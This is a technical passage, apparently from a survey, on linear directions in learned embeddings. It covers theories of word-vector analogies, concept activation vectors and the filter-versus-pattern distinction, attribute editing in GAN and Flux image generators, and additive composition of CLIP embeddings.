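Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that the offset from "king" to "queen" mostly does not depend on sentences that mention both words. When they removed sentences containing both words of a pair from the corpus, analogies still worked.

The attribute model explains this. With eight attributes, the table has 65,536 entries, and only 256 of them belong to pairs of words that differ in gender alone. Setting those entries to zero changes the table by an amount that grows at most with the square root of the number of words. The strengths of the main patterns grow with the number of words itself, so in a large vocabulary the patterns hardly change. The vector for "queen" depends on how often "queen" occurs near "she", "throne", "duke" and thousands of other words, and "king" is only one of them. When Korchinski and colleagues zeroed the matching entries in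 the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell only slightly.

The model also tolerates random noise and missing words. With twelve attributes, it still solved analogies very well with 85% of the words deleted, which removes more than 97% of the table. Random errors largely cancel because they differ from one entry to the next, but the tests did not include a systematic departure from independence, which would not cancel.

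### Bachelors and spinsters

Suppose two attributes do interact, so that the combination has an effect of its own. The simplest embedding with this property is

$$w = w_0 + \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \alpha_1 \alpha_2\, t$$

where the vector t is the interaction. The offset for changing the second attribute from −1 to +1 is 2u₂ + 2t when the first attribute is +1, and 2u₂ − 2t when it is −1. The two offsets differ by 4t, so the four corners miss a parallelogram by exactly that amount. The raw ratios above were a case of this, with t along the product coordinate.

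Being unmarried and being female plausibly interact in this way. (This is an illustration, not a measured case.) Adding the offset from "husband" to "wife" to "bachelor" ought to give "spinster". But "bachelor" suggests parties and eligibility while "spinster" suggests loneliness and age, and nothing similar separates "husband" from "wife". The PMI rows of the four words record such differences one context word at a time. For a context word c, the miss is

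$$\log \frac{p(c \mid \text{spinster})\; p(c \mid \text{husband})}{p(c \mid \text{bachelor})\; p(c \mid \text{wife})}$$

If "eligible" is 20 times as common near "bachelor" as near "spinster" but equally common near "husband" and "wife", its entry is −log 20, or about −3. We could also describe the interaction as a third attribute, disapproval, that "spinster" has and "bachelor" lacks. Then the two words would not be a matched pair.

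A small interaction is harmless. If t is perpendicular to u₂, the edited vector is closer to the target than to the start word when t is less than about 0.58 times the length of u₂. This threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0.5 between the offsets. The average cosine for inflection in the Google News vectors was 0.295, which interactions alone could produce only if t were about three quarters the length of u₂. Noise and multiple meanings presumably account for some of the gap.

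### Three earlier explanations

The condition that the miss be zero for every context word is older than the attribute model. The developers of GloVe conjectured in 2014 that an analogy holds when

$$\frac{p(c \mid \text{king})}{p(c \mid \text{queen})} = \frac{p(c \mid \text{man})}{p(c \mid \text{woman})}$$

for every c. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved this for word2vec vectors that reproduce the PMI table without error. What remains to be explained is why real text should satisfy the condition, and how far real embeddings tolerate violations of it.

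Arora and colleagues made the first rigorous attempt to explain the parallelograms in 2016. In their model, a vector for the current topic drifts at random over a sphere through the text, and words whose vectors point in a similar direction are likely to appear. If word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, their dot products approximate PMI, and the compression into few dimensions reduces the effect of small violations of the ratio condition. But Ethayarajh and colleagues cite measurements showing that word2vec vectors are not spread evenly. Korchinski and colleagues add that an even spread would make all the patterns in the PMI table equally strong, whereas their strengths vary widely. The model also assumes that the ratio condition roughly holds, so we can't use it to predict which relations do satisfy the condition.

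Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the text around one set, where its words appear together, has the same distribution of words as the text around the other. If {king, woman} paraphrases {queen, man}, then

$$v_{\text{queen}} = v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} + C^{\dagger}(\rho + \sigma + \tau)$$

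with a small ρ. The matrix C† projects from PMI rows down to embeddings. The paraphrase error ρ compares the words found around the two sets. The dependence errors, abbreviated here as σ and τ, measure whether "king" and "woman" attract each other more than "queen" and "man" do, near a given context word and overall. Word2vec's log k cancels because each side has two words.

The equation is true of any four words, so it explains analogies only if the errors are small. For each context word, the errors add up to the amount by which the analogy misses, which depends on pairs of words. The individual errors depend on counts of three words occurring together, which word2vec never uses. Fournier and Dunbar tested the account on a Wikipedia sample and found that only 16% of the sets needed for BATS occurred together within a five-word window. Word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same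 window still reached normal accuracy. Where the errors could be calculated, the paraphrase error was far from small. When about 100 million pairs were ranked by how well they paraphrased the first set, the correct pair typically came millions of places down the list. The errors were also fairly similar in size across relations, even though accuracy varied greatly, so they can't explain why some relations work and others fail.

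Ethayarajh and colleagues do address that question. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + \log p(x,y) = \log\,[\,p(x \mid y)\,p(y \mid x)\,]$$

The theorem rests on strong assumptions: the vectors reproduce the table exactly, every word is equally likely to recur near itself, and a word's two vectors differ only by a scale factor shared by all words. Under these assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as their csPMI rises, and an analogy holds exactly when opposite sides of the quadrilateral have equal csPMI and the four word vectors lie in a plane.

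The geometric step has a gap because equal csPMI is necessary for a parallelogram but does not guarantee one. In the earlier France and Beijing example, opposite sides have equal lengths and all four points lie in a plane, but the offsets are not parallel because the true pairs lie along the diagonals of a rectangle.

### Why some relations work better than others

If equal csPMI is necessary, vector arithmetic should do badly on relations whose pairs vary widely in csPMI. Ethayarajh and colleagues checked this on the fourteen Google categories and found a correlation of −0.70 between csPMI variance and accuracy. Common capitals had the lowest variance (0.35) and the highest accuracy (95.4%), while currencies had the highest variance (4.0) and the lowest accuracy (9.2%). They attribute the low accuracy on currencies to rarity. A country and its currency occurred together a median of 19 times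 in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 for common capitals, and small counts make both csPMI and the fitted vectors unreliable.

Of the three accounts, this one best explains the differences between relations, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Without currencies, the correlation in the published figures weakens to −0.57. Family relations and opposites have almost the same variance (2.9 and 3.0), yet their accuracies are 84% and 55%. More importantly, accuracy also correlates with the average csPMI, at 0.68. A high average means that the two words in each pair are close together, which in itself makes the lookup easier. We can't separate these two explanations using the fourteen categories. Some failures may also come from words with several meanings, because a word's vector mixes all its meanings. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect "open is to closed as high is to low" to fail for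 this reason.

Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, list how much more often each context word appears near one word of a pair than near the other. Their embedding method pulls together words that co-occur and pushes others apart. They prove that, with this method, if one pair's list is a multiple of another's, the two offsets are parallel and their lengths differ by the same multiple.

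The lists for "prevent, preventing" and "follow, following" had a cosine of 0.99, while those for "monkey, infant" and "fox, cub" had a cosine of 0.0001. These are extreme examples, but they show that the difference between relations is already in the text before any training. "Infant" probably appears mostly in sentences about people, so its neighbours would differ from those of "cub".

Even when the lists pointed in nearly the same direction, their vector lengths often differed. Of 984 analogies with a cosine of at least 0.9, only 210 had lists whose lengths were within 5% of each other. The rest are better described as sharing a direction without having additive structure. Among the 210, the edited vector was closest to the right word 65% of the time, compared with 27% for all the analogies tested.

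None of these accounts lets us predict from a relation's meaning how well vector arithmetic will work for it. The attribute model comes closest to explaining why some relations fail: they may have a weak effect on context or, once we add t, involve interactions between attributes. But Korchinski and colleagues assume that attributes act independently, and we would have to measure the interactions for each relation to find out how much of the variation they explain.

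### Months on a circle

Two papers from 2026 extend this approach to properties with more than two values and test the predictions in language models as well as word vectors. Karkada and colleagues consider continuous properties, such as the time of year. If the frequency with which two months occur together depends only on the time between them, the strongest patterns are a sine and a cosine of the time of year, and the months form a circle. They found this circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of a large language model. The circle remained even when they removed all co-occurrences between months, because words like "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season.

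When months lie on a circle, no single offset means "one month later". The step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so adding the January step to July gives a vector whose nearest month is June. A rotation by 30 degrees would move every month to the next one. Historical years lie on an open curve, where the step from one year to the next also keeps changing direction, but a linear probe can still recover the year from enough coordinates.

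Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, study nested categories. Words that are closer in a tree of concepts occur together more often. From this, they derive that the strongest patterns separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and weaker ones separate finer branches, such as birds from fish. Vectors from word2vec matched these predictions much better than they did when the labels were shuffled. The same was true of the output vectors that Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, uses to score possible next words. In the idealised theory, the pattern that separates birds from fish is zero for every plant, so a bird-to-fish direction has no meaning for "flower" and could transfer only among animals.

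Both theories apply to word embeddings, and neither yet covers how a language model trains or uses context. Context matters for a word like "May", which is both a month and a common verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the language model's month vectors became more circular from layer to layer.

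## Classifier directions in image networks: from concept vectors to face editing

In word analogies, the direction comes from pairs of words. Photographs rarely come in matched pairs, so researchers studying image networks usually train a linear classifier to separate images that have a property from images that lack it, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. They can then use the direction to measure how much the property affects an image classification network's output, or add it to an image generation network's input to change what the picture shows.

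### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find one for stripes, they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through a trained network, and record the embeddings at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. The classifier's weights form a vector perpendicular to the boundary between the sets (the boundary's normal). They scale this vector to length 1 to get the concept activation vector v. For some concepts they used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

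To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", they compute how fast the zebra score h changes as the embedding f(x) moves along v:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

This is a targeted, infinitesimal shift, and the rest of the network computes the result. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, the results matched common sense, with red mattering for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

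The score counts only signs, so a barely measurable response counts as much as a strong one. It also relies on v representing only stripes. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. They present this as a way to uncover biases in the example pictures. Such biases are a risk for editing, because adding the CEO vector might well add a suit.

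### Filters and patterns

A probe's weights partly serve to cancel other properties, as the wetness and greenness example showed. Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter and contrast it with a pattern, which describes how the data change with the property. They also found a way to convert one into the other, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives for a linear classifier as

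$$p = \mathrm{Cov}(x)\, w$$

Here w is the filter, p is the pattern, and Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The product Cov(x)·w equals the covariance of x with the score w·x, so each entry of the pattern measures how one coordinate varies with the score. If the filter uses a coordinate only to cancel noise, that coordinate does not vary with the score, and its entry in the pattern is zero.

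The conversion does not separate correlated properties. Let x = a·u + b·v, where the properties a and b have unit variance and correlation ρ, and suppose that the probe reads a exactly. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x)\, w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, a) = u + \rho v$$

If the two properties are independent, the pattern is u, the clean direction for a. Otherwise it also contains some of v, just as the difference between the average embeddings of wet and dry places contained some greenness. Pahde and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, the pattern is the difference between the average embeddings of the two classes.

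Unlike patterns, filters can also move away from the true direction when the units of the coordinates change. If the true direction and the filter are both (1, 1), multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 changes the true direction to (10, 1). The filter's first weight must be divided by 10 to produce the same scores, so the filter becomes (0.1, 1), and the cosine between the two directions falls from 1 to 0.20. Pahde and colleagues prove this for logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. They add that people who train concept vectors commonly skip the rescaling that would reduce the problem.

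Their second proof concerns noise that affects several coordinates at once. If the true direction is (1, 0), and the noise has variance 1 along the diagonal plus independent variance 0.1 in each coordinate, their formula gives (1, −0.83) as the weights with the least noise for a given separation of the classes. This filter is 40 degrees away from the true direction it is supposed to represent.

### Timestamps on skin lesions

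To check this in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues made matched pairs of images by pasting timestamps onto photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of children's hands and swapping single parts of computer-drawn birds. They compared each pair's true offset with the directions from the two methods. At every layer of VGG16, an image classifier, the pattern had a higher cosine similarity with the true offsets than the filter did, although the filter was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

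Pahde and colleagues compared the filter and the pattern as ways to correct a VGG16 network. They had trained the network on data in which only melanomas carried timestamps, so it learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. They then retrained it with a penalty for responding to changes along the estimated timestamp direction. When every test image carried a timestamp, the original network's accuracy was 28%. Retraining raised it to 36% with a filter from a support vector machine, the usual kind of classifier for this purpose, and to 69% with the pattern. On images without timestamps, accuracy was 82% before retraining and 80% after retraining with the pattern.

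The pattern did not always give better results than a filter. On the X-rays in another network, ResNet18, a filter from logistic regression led to 74% accuracy and the pattern to 67%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with brightness. If so, this is an effect of the ρv term, since penalising the pattern would also penalise those signals.

### Red triangles

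In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied correlated concepts directly. They generated pictures of simple shapes, controlling how often colours, shapes and textures occurred together, and trained a network on each version of the dataset. When every combination was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine between the two vectors was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the cosine was nearly as high as that between two vectors trained for the same concept.

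In the second version, where triangles could have any colour but nothing else was red, the class "striped triangles" had a high TCAV score for red. Colour is not part of that class's definition, and the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not use red and that the score is misleading. That seems likely but does not quite follow, because red was evidence for a triangle in the training data, and a network could respond slightly to it without making any mistakes.

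Vectors for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines with one another, so the vector for red also meant "not blue" and "not green".

The choice of examples also affects the vector. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for medical features of skin lesions, such as irregular streaks. The classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time when the contrast images were random, and 60–75% of the time when experts had labelled those images as lacking the feature. Vectors trained on stripes in the left half of the picture also differed from those trained on stripes in the right half. In a network whose classes depended on position, the left-hand vector had a high score for "striped triangles on the left", while the right-hand vector's score often did not differ significantly from chance.

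### One concept, several layers

A network has many layers, and each of them gives its own vector for a concept. Nicolson and colleagues ask whether the vectors from two layers can be equivalent. Let f be the part of the network that turns the first layer's embedding into the second's. Adding v₁ at the first layer has the same effect as adding v₂ at the second only if

$$f(x + v_1) = f(x) + v_2$$

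for every embedding x. They prove that this requires f to be linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. Many layers, for example, replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to a coordinate of −3 then has no effect on the next layer, while adding 1 to a coordinate of 2 raises the output by 1. No single v₂ matches both.

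In a ResNet-50 network, the vectors for stripes at neighbouring layers were more consistent than random ones, but an error remained even when Nicolson and colleagues optimised v₂ to match v₁. TCAV scores can therefore conflict between layers. In one network trained on shapes, the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers could detect crosses at both. In only 14% of concept-class combinations in ResNet-50, and 23% in the shape network, did at least a quarter of the significant scores disagree with the others about the direction of the influence. A direction is therefore specific to both a layer and a network, and an edit that works at one layer may not work at another.

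### Moving a face along a boundary

When we add a vector to an embedding in a generative adversarial network (GAN), we can see the result as a picture, whereas in a classifier we see only changes in some scores. A GAN has a generator, which learns to produce pictures that a second part of the network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator starts from a vector of random numbers, called the latent code, which serves as the picture's embedding. It can turn any edited code into a picture, so we can inspect the edit without a nearest-neighbour lookup.

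Radford, Metz and Chintala applied word-style arithmetic to such codes in 2015. They took the code of a smiling woman, subtracted that of a woman with a neutral expression, added that of a neutral man, and got a smiling man. Results from single pictures were unstable, so they averaged the codes of three pictures for each term. The code for one smiling woman also determines her pose, hair and lighting, so an offset between two faces includes differences in all of these. Averaging n codes shrinks the accidental part by a factor of √n, about 1.7 for three pictures and 100 for ten thousand. But like the pattern, an average keeps whatever regularly occurs with smiling.

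In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) replaced the averages with a classifier, a method known as InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, an early generator of high-resolution portraits, and used an image classifier to score each face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier on 70% of their latent codes. The editing direction n is the unit normal to the linear classifier's boundary, and editing a code z with strength α gives z + αn.

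The boundaries separated the held-out extreme faces with 98% accuracy for age and 96% for eyeglasses. On the 480,000 other faces, accuracy was 75% for age and 80% for eyeglasses. Moving a code across a boundary usually changed the attribute as intended, but at distances of more than about 5 from the boundary, the faces no longer looked like the same person. The generator almost never receives such codes as input, because fewer than one in a million random codes are that far from a given boundary.

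In this space the difference between filters and patterns disappears. The coordinates of PGGAN's codes are independent and have unit variance, so their covariance matrix is the identity and Cov(z)·w is simply w. (Whitening gives other embeddings the same property by rescaling them.) The correlation between attributes remains. If each score is linear in the code, the correlation between two scores equals the cosine between their normals. The measurements of Shen and colleagues come close to this:

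| Attributes | Cosine between normals | Correlation across generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

A positive gender score means male. In PGGAN's training photographs, older men were more likely to wear eyeglasses, and the same correlation appears in the images it generates and in its attribute directions. The pose and smile directions were nearly perpendicular to all the others.

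### What an edit for eyeglasses does to age

An extended version of this work, by Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, measures collateral change by re-scoring. It moves 2,000 faces along one direction and has the classifier score all five attributes again. For PGGAN, the average changes were:

| Edit | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make older | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
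| Add eyeglasses | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The eyeglasses edit changed the gender score more than it changed the eyeglasses score. Neither edit changed the pose or smile score by more than 0.03, so the unintended changes were mostly in the correlated attributes.

Making faces older barely affected eyeglasses, while adding eyeglasses clearly made faces older. Most of this asymmetry seems to come from the scale of the scores, although Shen and colleagues point it out as information that a cosine can't provide. The eyeglasses score is hard to move in general and rises by only 0.24 even under its own edit. Making faces older raised it by 0.08, a third as much. Adding eyeglasses raised the age score by 0.19, which is 38% of the 0.50 rise from the age edit. Both ratios are close to the cosine of 0.38.

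The same classifier labelled the training faces and evaluates the edits. If it tends to label grey-haired people as wearing eyeglasses, the error affects both the direction and the test.

### Projecting out a second attribute

Shen and colleagues correct for a second attribute by removing its direction from the first:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

The result is perpendicular to n₂, so moving along it leaves n₂·z unchanged. If the second attribute depends only on n₂·z, it stays fixed. To hold several attributes fixed, they remove the part of n₁ that lies in the span of those attributes' normals. In their examples, faces edited to look older tended to become male, and the corrected direction largely prevented this.

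The correction weakens the edit. Write c for the cosine between n₁ and n₂. The corrected direction has length √(1 − c²), and its dot product with n₁ is 1 − c². After rescaling it to length 1, a unit step changes the target score by

$$\frac{1 - c^2}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}} = \sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

times as much as a unit step along n₁. At a cosine of 0.6 this is 0.8, so the corrected direction keeps 80% of the effect, and the same change in the target requires a step 25% longer. For age with eyeglasses held fixed (c = 0.38) it keeps 92%. Adding eyeglasses with both age and gender held fixed keeps 84%, according to the cosines in the table. These costs are modest, but they grow quickly for closely related attributes. At a cosine of 0.95 only 31% remains, and the step has to be more than three times as long, which brings the code closer to the distance at which faces lose their identity.

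To hold a property fixed, an edit has to be perpendicular to the filter that reads the property, so the filter is the vector to project out. In PGGAN's codes the filter and the pattern are the same, but elsewhere the choice of vector matters. In the wetness and greenness example, projecting the greenness filter out of the wetness pattern (1.3, 0.4) leaves (1.3, 0), the clean direction. Projecting out the greenness direction instead leaves a multiple of the wetness filter.

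### Perpendicular normals without independent edits

The correction stops working in StyleGAN, a newer generator that transforms the random code into a second code and draws the face from that. The space of these second codes is called W. Almost all the attribute normals in W are already perpendicular to one another, so subtracting a projection barely changes them. Edits in W are cleaner overall than edits of the original code, especially over long distances, but making a face older can still add eyeglasses. Shen and colleagues describe the age direction as including eyeglasses even though it is perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction.

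This would be impossible if the eyeglasses in the picture depended only on the dot product of the code with the eyeglasses normal. So either the classifier estimated the normal badly or the dependence is not linear. Shen and colleagues suspect that linear boundaries are inaccurate in W, whose codes have a more complicated distribution than PGGAN's. They suggest trying non-linear classifiers.

Non-linearity alone can cause this problem. Suppose a code has two independent coordinates a and b, symmetric around zero, with age equal to a and the tendency to wear eyeglasses equal to b + a². Over the whole population, a² is uncorrelated with a, so the best linear predictor of eyeglasses ignores a. The normals for age and eyeglasses are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Yet raising a from 1 to 2 raises the tendency to wear eyeglasses by 3. The normals describe averages over all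 faces, so they can miss how the generator responds near the face being edited.

StyleGAN feeds the code into each of its 18 layers separately, so an edit can be confined to some of them. Applying a pose edit at only the first two layers changed the pose score by 0.42, compared with 0.51 when it was applied at all layers. A smile edit restricted to the same two layers changed the smile score by just 0.02, compared with 0.50 for all layers.

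### Single channels and attribute dependency

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, go further and edit individual numbers. StyleGAN2, the next version of the generator, converts its code into 9,088 settings, each controlling one channel in one layer. To find the channel for grey hair, Wu and colleagues average the settings of 10 to 30 grey-haired faces and look for the channels that differ most consistently from the overall average. This is close to taking a difference between averages, but they then keep only one setting, which removes most of the other traits that accompany grey hair.

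The method found at least one clean single-channel control for 16 of the 26 attributes examined. It found none for "young", although grey hair, wrinkles and eyeglasses each had one. If making someone look older also gives them grey hair, no measurement settles whether that is an unwanted side effect or part of what the edit was for.

To compare methods, Wu and colleagues propose a measure called attribute dependency. They edit each face until a classifier's score for the target attribute has changed by a fixed amount, and then record how far the scores for the k other attributes have moved. (The scores are logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, which keep changing even when the probability is close to 0 or 1.) Mean attribute dependency is

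$$\text{mean-AD} = E\left[\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

where t is the target, Δlᵢ is the change in the score for attribute i and σ(lᵢ) is the standard deviation of that score over many generated faces. The paper prints the formula without the absolute value signs, but rises and falls would cancel without them. Max attribute dependency takes the largest change instead of the average, and so detects an edit that disturbs one attribute badly and leaves thirty alone.

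Fixing the target change makes the comparison fair, because a method can't score well by barely changing the image. Wu and colleagues also include a control that leaves the code unchanged and alters only the generator's random fine detail, so any change in the scores is classifier noise.

The remaining weakness is that the classifiers have learned the same correlations as the generators. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier may miss lipstick on a man and a grey-hair classifier may miss grey hair on a woman. They therefore use the change in a classifier's score and ignore whether the score itself is positive or negative. This helps, but an edit that makes a face more masculine could still raise the grey-hair score without changing the hair.

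The single channels had lower attribute dependency than InterFaceGAN and another earlier method for gender, grey hair and lipstick at every edit strength. The comparison covers only attributes with a single-channel control, which leaves out attributes like youth, for which the method found none. The ranking is now mostly of historical interest because newer generators have replaced these models.

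### Real photographs

The faces edited so far were all produced by the generator. To edit a photograph, we first have to find a code from which the generator reproduces it, and a direction learned on generated faces may not transfer to that code. Shen and colleagues obtained poor likenesses with PGGAN, which in one case turned a photograph of an East Asian person into a Western-looking face. Their results with StyleGAN were much better.

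Wu and colleagues found that fitting all the channel settings freely reproduced photographs most accurately but gave the least natural edits, while fitting a single code in W did the opposite. With thousands of free numbers, the fitting procedure can match a photograph using combinations that the generator never produces by itself, and the directions do not work reliably on those combinations. As a compromise, they trained a second network to guess the settings, then refined the guess in only a few steps.

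### Generators that work in steps

Diffusion and flow models have since replaced GANs as the leading image generators. They start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps, guided by a text prompt. No single code determines the whole picture, so it is less obvious where to add a direction. Researchers have tried a middle layer of the network, the embedding of the prompt, the noise and the network's weights. In *FluxSpace*, Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024) argue that most of these approaches leave attributes entangled, and that editing the weights requires extra training.

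Their own method edits Flux, a flow model, at its attention layers, where patches of the picture exchange information with the words of the prompt. To add eyeglasses, they compute a layer's output three times for the same unfinished picture: with the original prompt, with the prompt "eyeglasses" and with an empty prompt. Call these outputs l, l_e and l₀. The edited output is

$$l + \lambda \left( l_e - \frac{l_e \cdot l_0}{\|l_0\|^2}\, l_0 \right)$$

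with λ as the strength. The term in brackets is a projection of the same form as InterFaceGAN's. But it removes what the layer would have produced without any prompt, and does not name an attribute such as age to protect. The method also recomputes the direction for every picture, layer and step, so it does not need a common direction that works for all faces.

A mask can further limit the edit to the relevant parts of the image. Dalva and colleagues measure how strongly each patch responds to the word "eyeglasses" and apply the change only where the response is high. In their examples, this preserved a person's facial expression when they added sunglasses. A mask protects the background well, but it can't separate two properties that show in the same patch, such as age and gender in the skin around the eyes.

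Starting the edit at an earlier step, when the picture is still mostly noise, allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

The evaluation used 60 pictures and two edits, eyeglasses and smile. One score measured how well the edited picture matched the text, and two others measured how similar it was to the original. For eyeglasses, the results for FluxSpace and two of the four competing methods were:

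| Method | Match with text | Similarity to original (CLIP) | Similarity to original (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FluxSpace | 0.318 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| RF-Inversion | 0.305 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| LEDITS++ | 0.372 | 0.864 | 0.918 |

FluxSpace beat RF-Inversion on all three scores. LEDITS++ matched the text better than FluxSpace but also changed the picture more. This comparison is harder to interpret because the evaluation, unlike attribute dependency, does not hold the strength of the edit constant. Fifty people also rated how well each method made the requested change while keeping the person's features, and FluxSpace averaged 4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the next best method.

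None of these scores measures particular attributes. If adding eyeglasses to a face also made it look older, as it did in PGGAN, the similarity scores would drop a little, but they wouldn't show that age was the reason. Re-scoring the edited pictures for age and gender would show that.

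## Building an embedding by adding concepts: sentences and images

Each edit so far has added a direction to an existing embedding. A stronger claim is that the whole embedding is a sum of concept vectors, so the vector for "blue bike" is a vector for blue plus a vector for bike. If this were true, we could build the embedding of a combination that nobody had photographed or described. Most tests of the claim use CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into vectors in the same space. CLIP's training raises the cosine between a picture and its own caption and lowers the cosine between the picture and other captions.

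### A vector for blue

Even when embeddings are exactly additive, their parts are not unique. We can add any vector to every colour and subtract it from every object without changing a single sum. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by separating out the average of all the embeddings, u₀:

$$u_{(c,o)} = u_0 + u_c + u_o$$

The colour vectors must now sum to zero, and so must the object vectors. This leaves only one solution. The vector for blue describes how blue differs from the other colours in the set, so it changes if we include another colour.

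Real embeddings are never exactly additive, but averages give the closest additive approximation. The vector for blue is the average embedding of all the blue things, minus u₀. Trager and colleagues call these vectors ideal words because they are not the embeddings of actual words.

Suppose "red bike" is at (1, 0), "blue bike" at (3, 0), "red house" at (1, 4) and "blue house" at (5, 4). The overall average, u₀, is (2.5, 2). The two blue things average (4, 2), and subtracting u₀ gives the ideal word for blue, (1.5, 0). The ideal word for bike, calculated the same way, is (−0.5, −2). Adding both to u₀ gives (3.5, 0), which is 0.5 away from the true embedding of "blue bike". The other three sums are also off by 0.5, because going from red to blue moves a bike by 2 and a house by 4.

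An embedding built by addition is sometimes more useful than the one it approximates. A text encoder encodes "green house" as a phrase, so "house" affects what "green" means. Trager and colleagues averaged over five colours and four objects to get an ideal word for green, added it to the one for house, and gave the sum to an image generator. In this sum, "green" meant the colour, as it does with most objects.

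### What an additive caption assumes about a picture

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, analyse the part that the sum misses, which they call an interaction. For "blue bike" it is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(u_{\text{blue bike}} - u_{\text{red bike}} - u_{\text{blue house}} + u_{\text{red house}})$$

or (−0.5, 0) in the example. Apart from its sign, this is the vector t from the example of bachelors and spinsters. With three or more properties, there can also be interactions among three at a time, and so on.

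We can also describe additive structure in terms of probabilities. For a picture with embedding v, CLIP gives each caption a probability proportional to the exponential of u·v. If the caption embeddings are additive, the exponential splits into a factor for the colour and a factor for the object:

$$p(c, o \mid \text{picture}) \;\propto\; e^{u_c \cdot v}\; e^{u_o \cdot v}$$

Colour and object are then independent, given the picture. Trager and colleagues prove that the reverse holds if the picture embeddings span the whole space. The 2024 paper extends the result to any pattern of independence among several properties, including properties of the input. Each pattern requires certain interactions to have a dot product of zero with the vectors on the other side. An interaction can therefore be present but have no effect on any probability, if it is perpendicular to every vector the model compares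 it with.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for a picture of a single object, but it fails for a picture of a blue bike in front of a red house. Additive captions have the same red-to-blue step for bikes and houses, so

$$(u_{\text{blue bike}} - u_{\text{red bike}})\cdot v = (u_{\text{blue house}} - u_{\text{red house}})\cdot v$$

For this picture, the left side should be positive and the right side negative. No additive set of captions can satisfy both.

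### Adding on a sphere

We can write a caption for any combination of concepts, but photographs are harder to find. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) points out that some combinations, such as blue dogs, hardly exist, and that a picture of a red car also shows a road or a driver. The geometry of CLIP vectors also makes addition difficult. Their length carries no meaning, so users rescale them to length 1, which puts them on a sphere, and the sum of two points on a sphere is usually not on the sphere.

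Berasi and colleagues therefore do the addition in a tangent space, a flat space that touches the sphere at one point, like a sheet of card against a globe. They choose the average position of the embeddings, μ, as the point of contact. Each embedding becomes an arrow from μ, with a length equal to its angular distance from μ. They average the arrows of all the pictures of each combination, giving more weight to pictures that match the caption well. The arrow for blue is the average over all the combinations that include blue, and the arrow for bike is the average over those that include bike. They add the two and convert the sum t back into a point on the sphere:

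$$\mathrm{Exp}_\mu(t) = \cos(\|t\|)\,\mu + \sin(\|t\|)\,\frac{t}{\|t\|}$$

An example on the unit circle shows the difference from ordinary addition. Put μ at (1, 0), and suppose blue and bike each move a point 30 degrees in the same direction. In the tangent space, they add up to 60 degrees. In ordinary addition, each is the straight offset (−0.13, 0.5), and adding it twice to μ gives (0.73, 1), which is at 54 degrees and has length 1.24.

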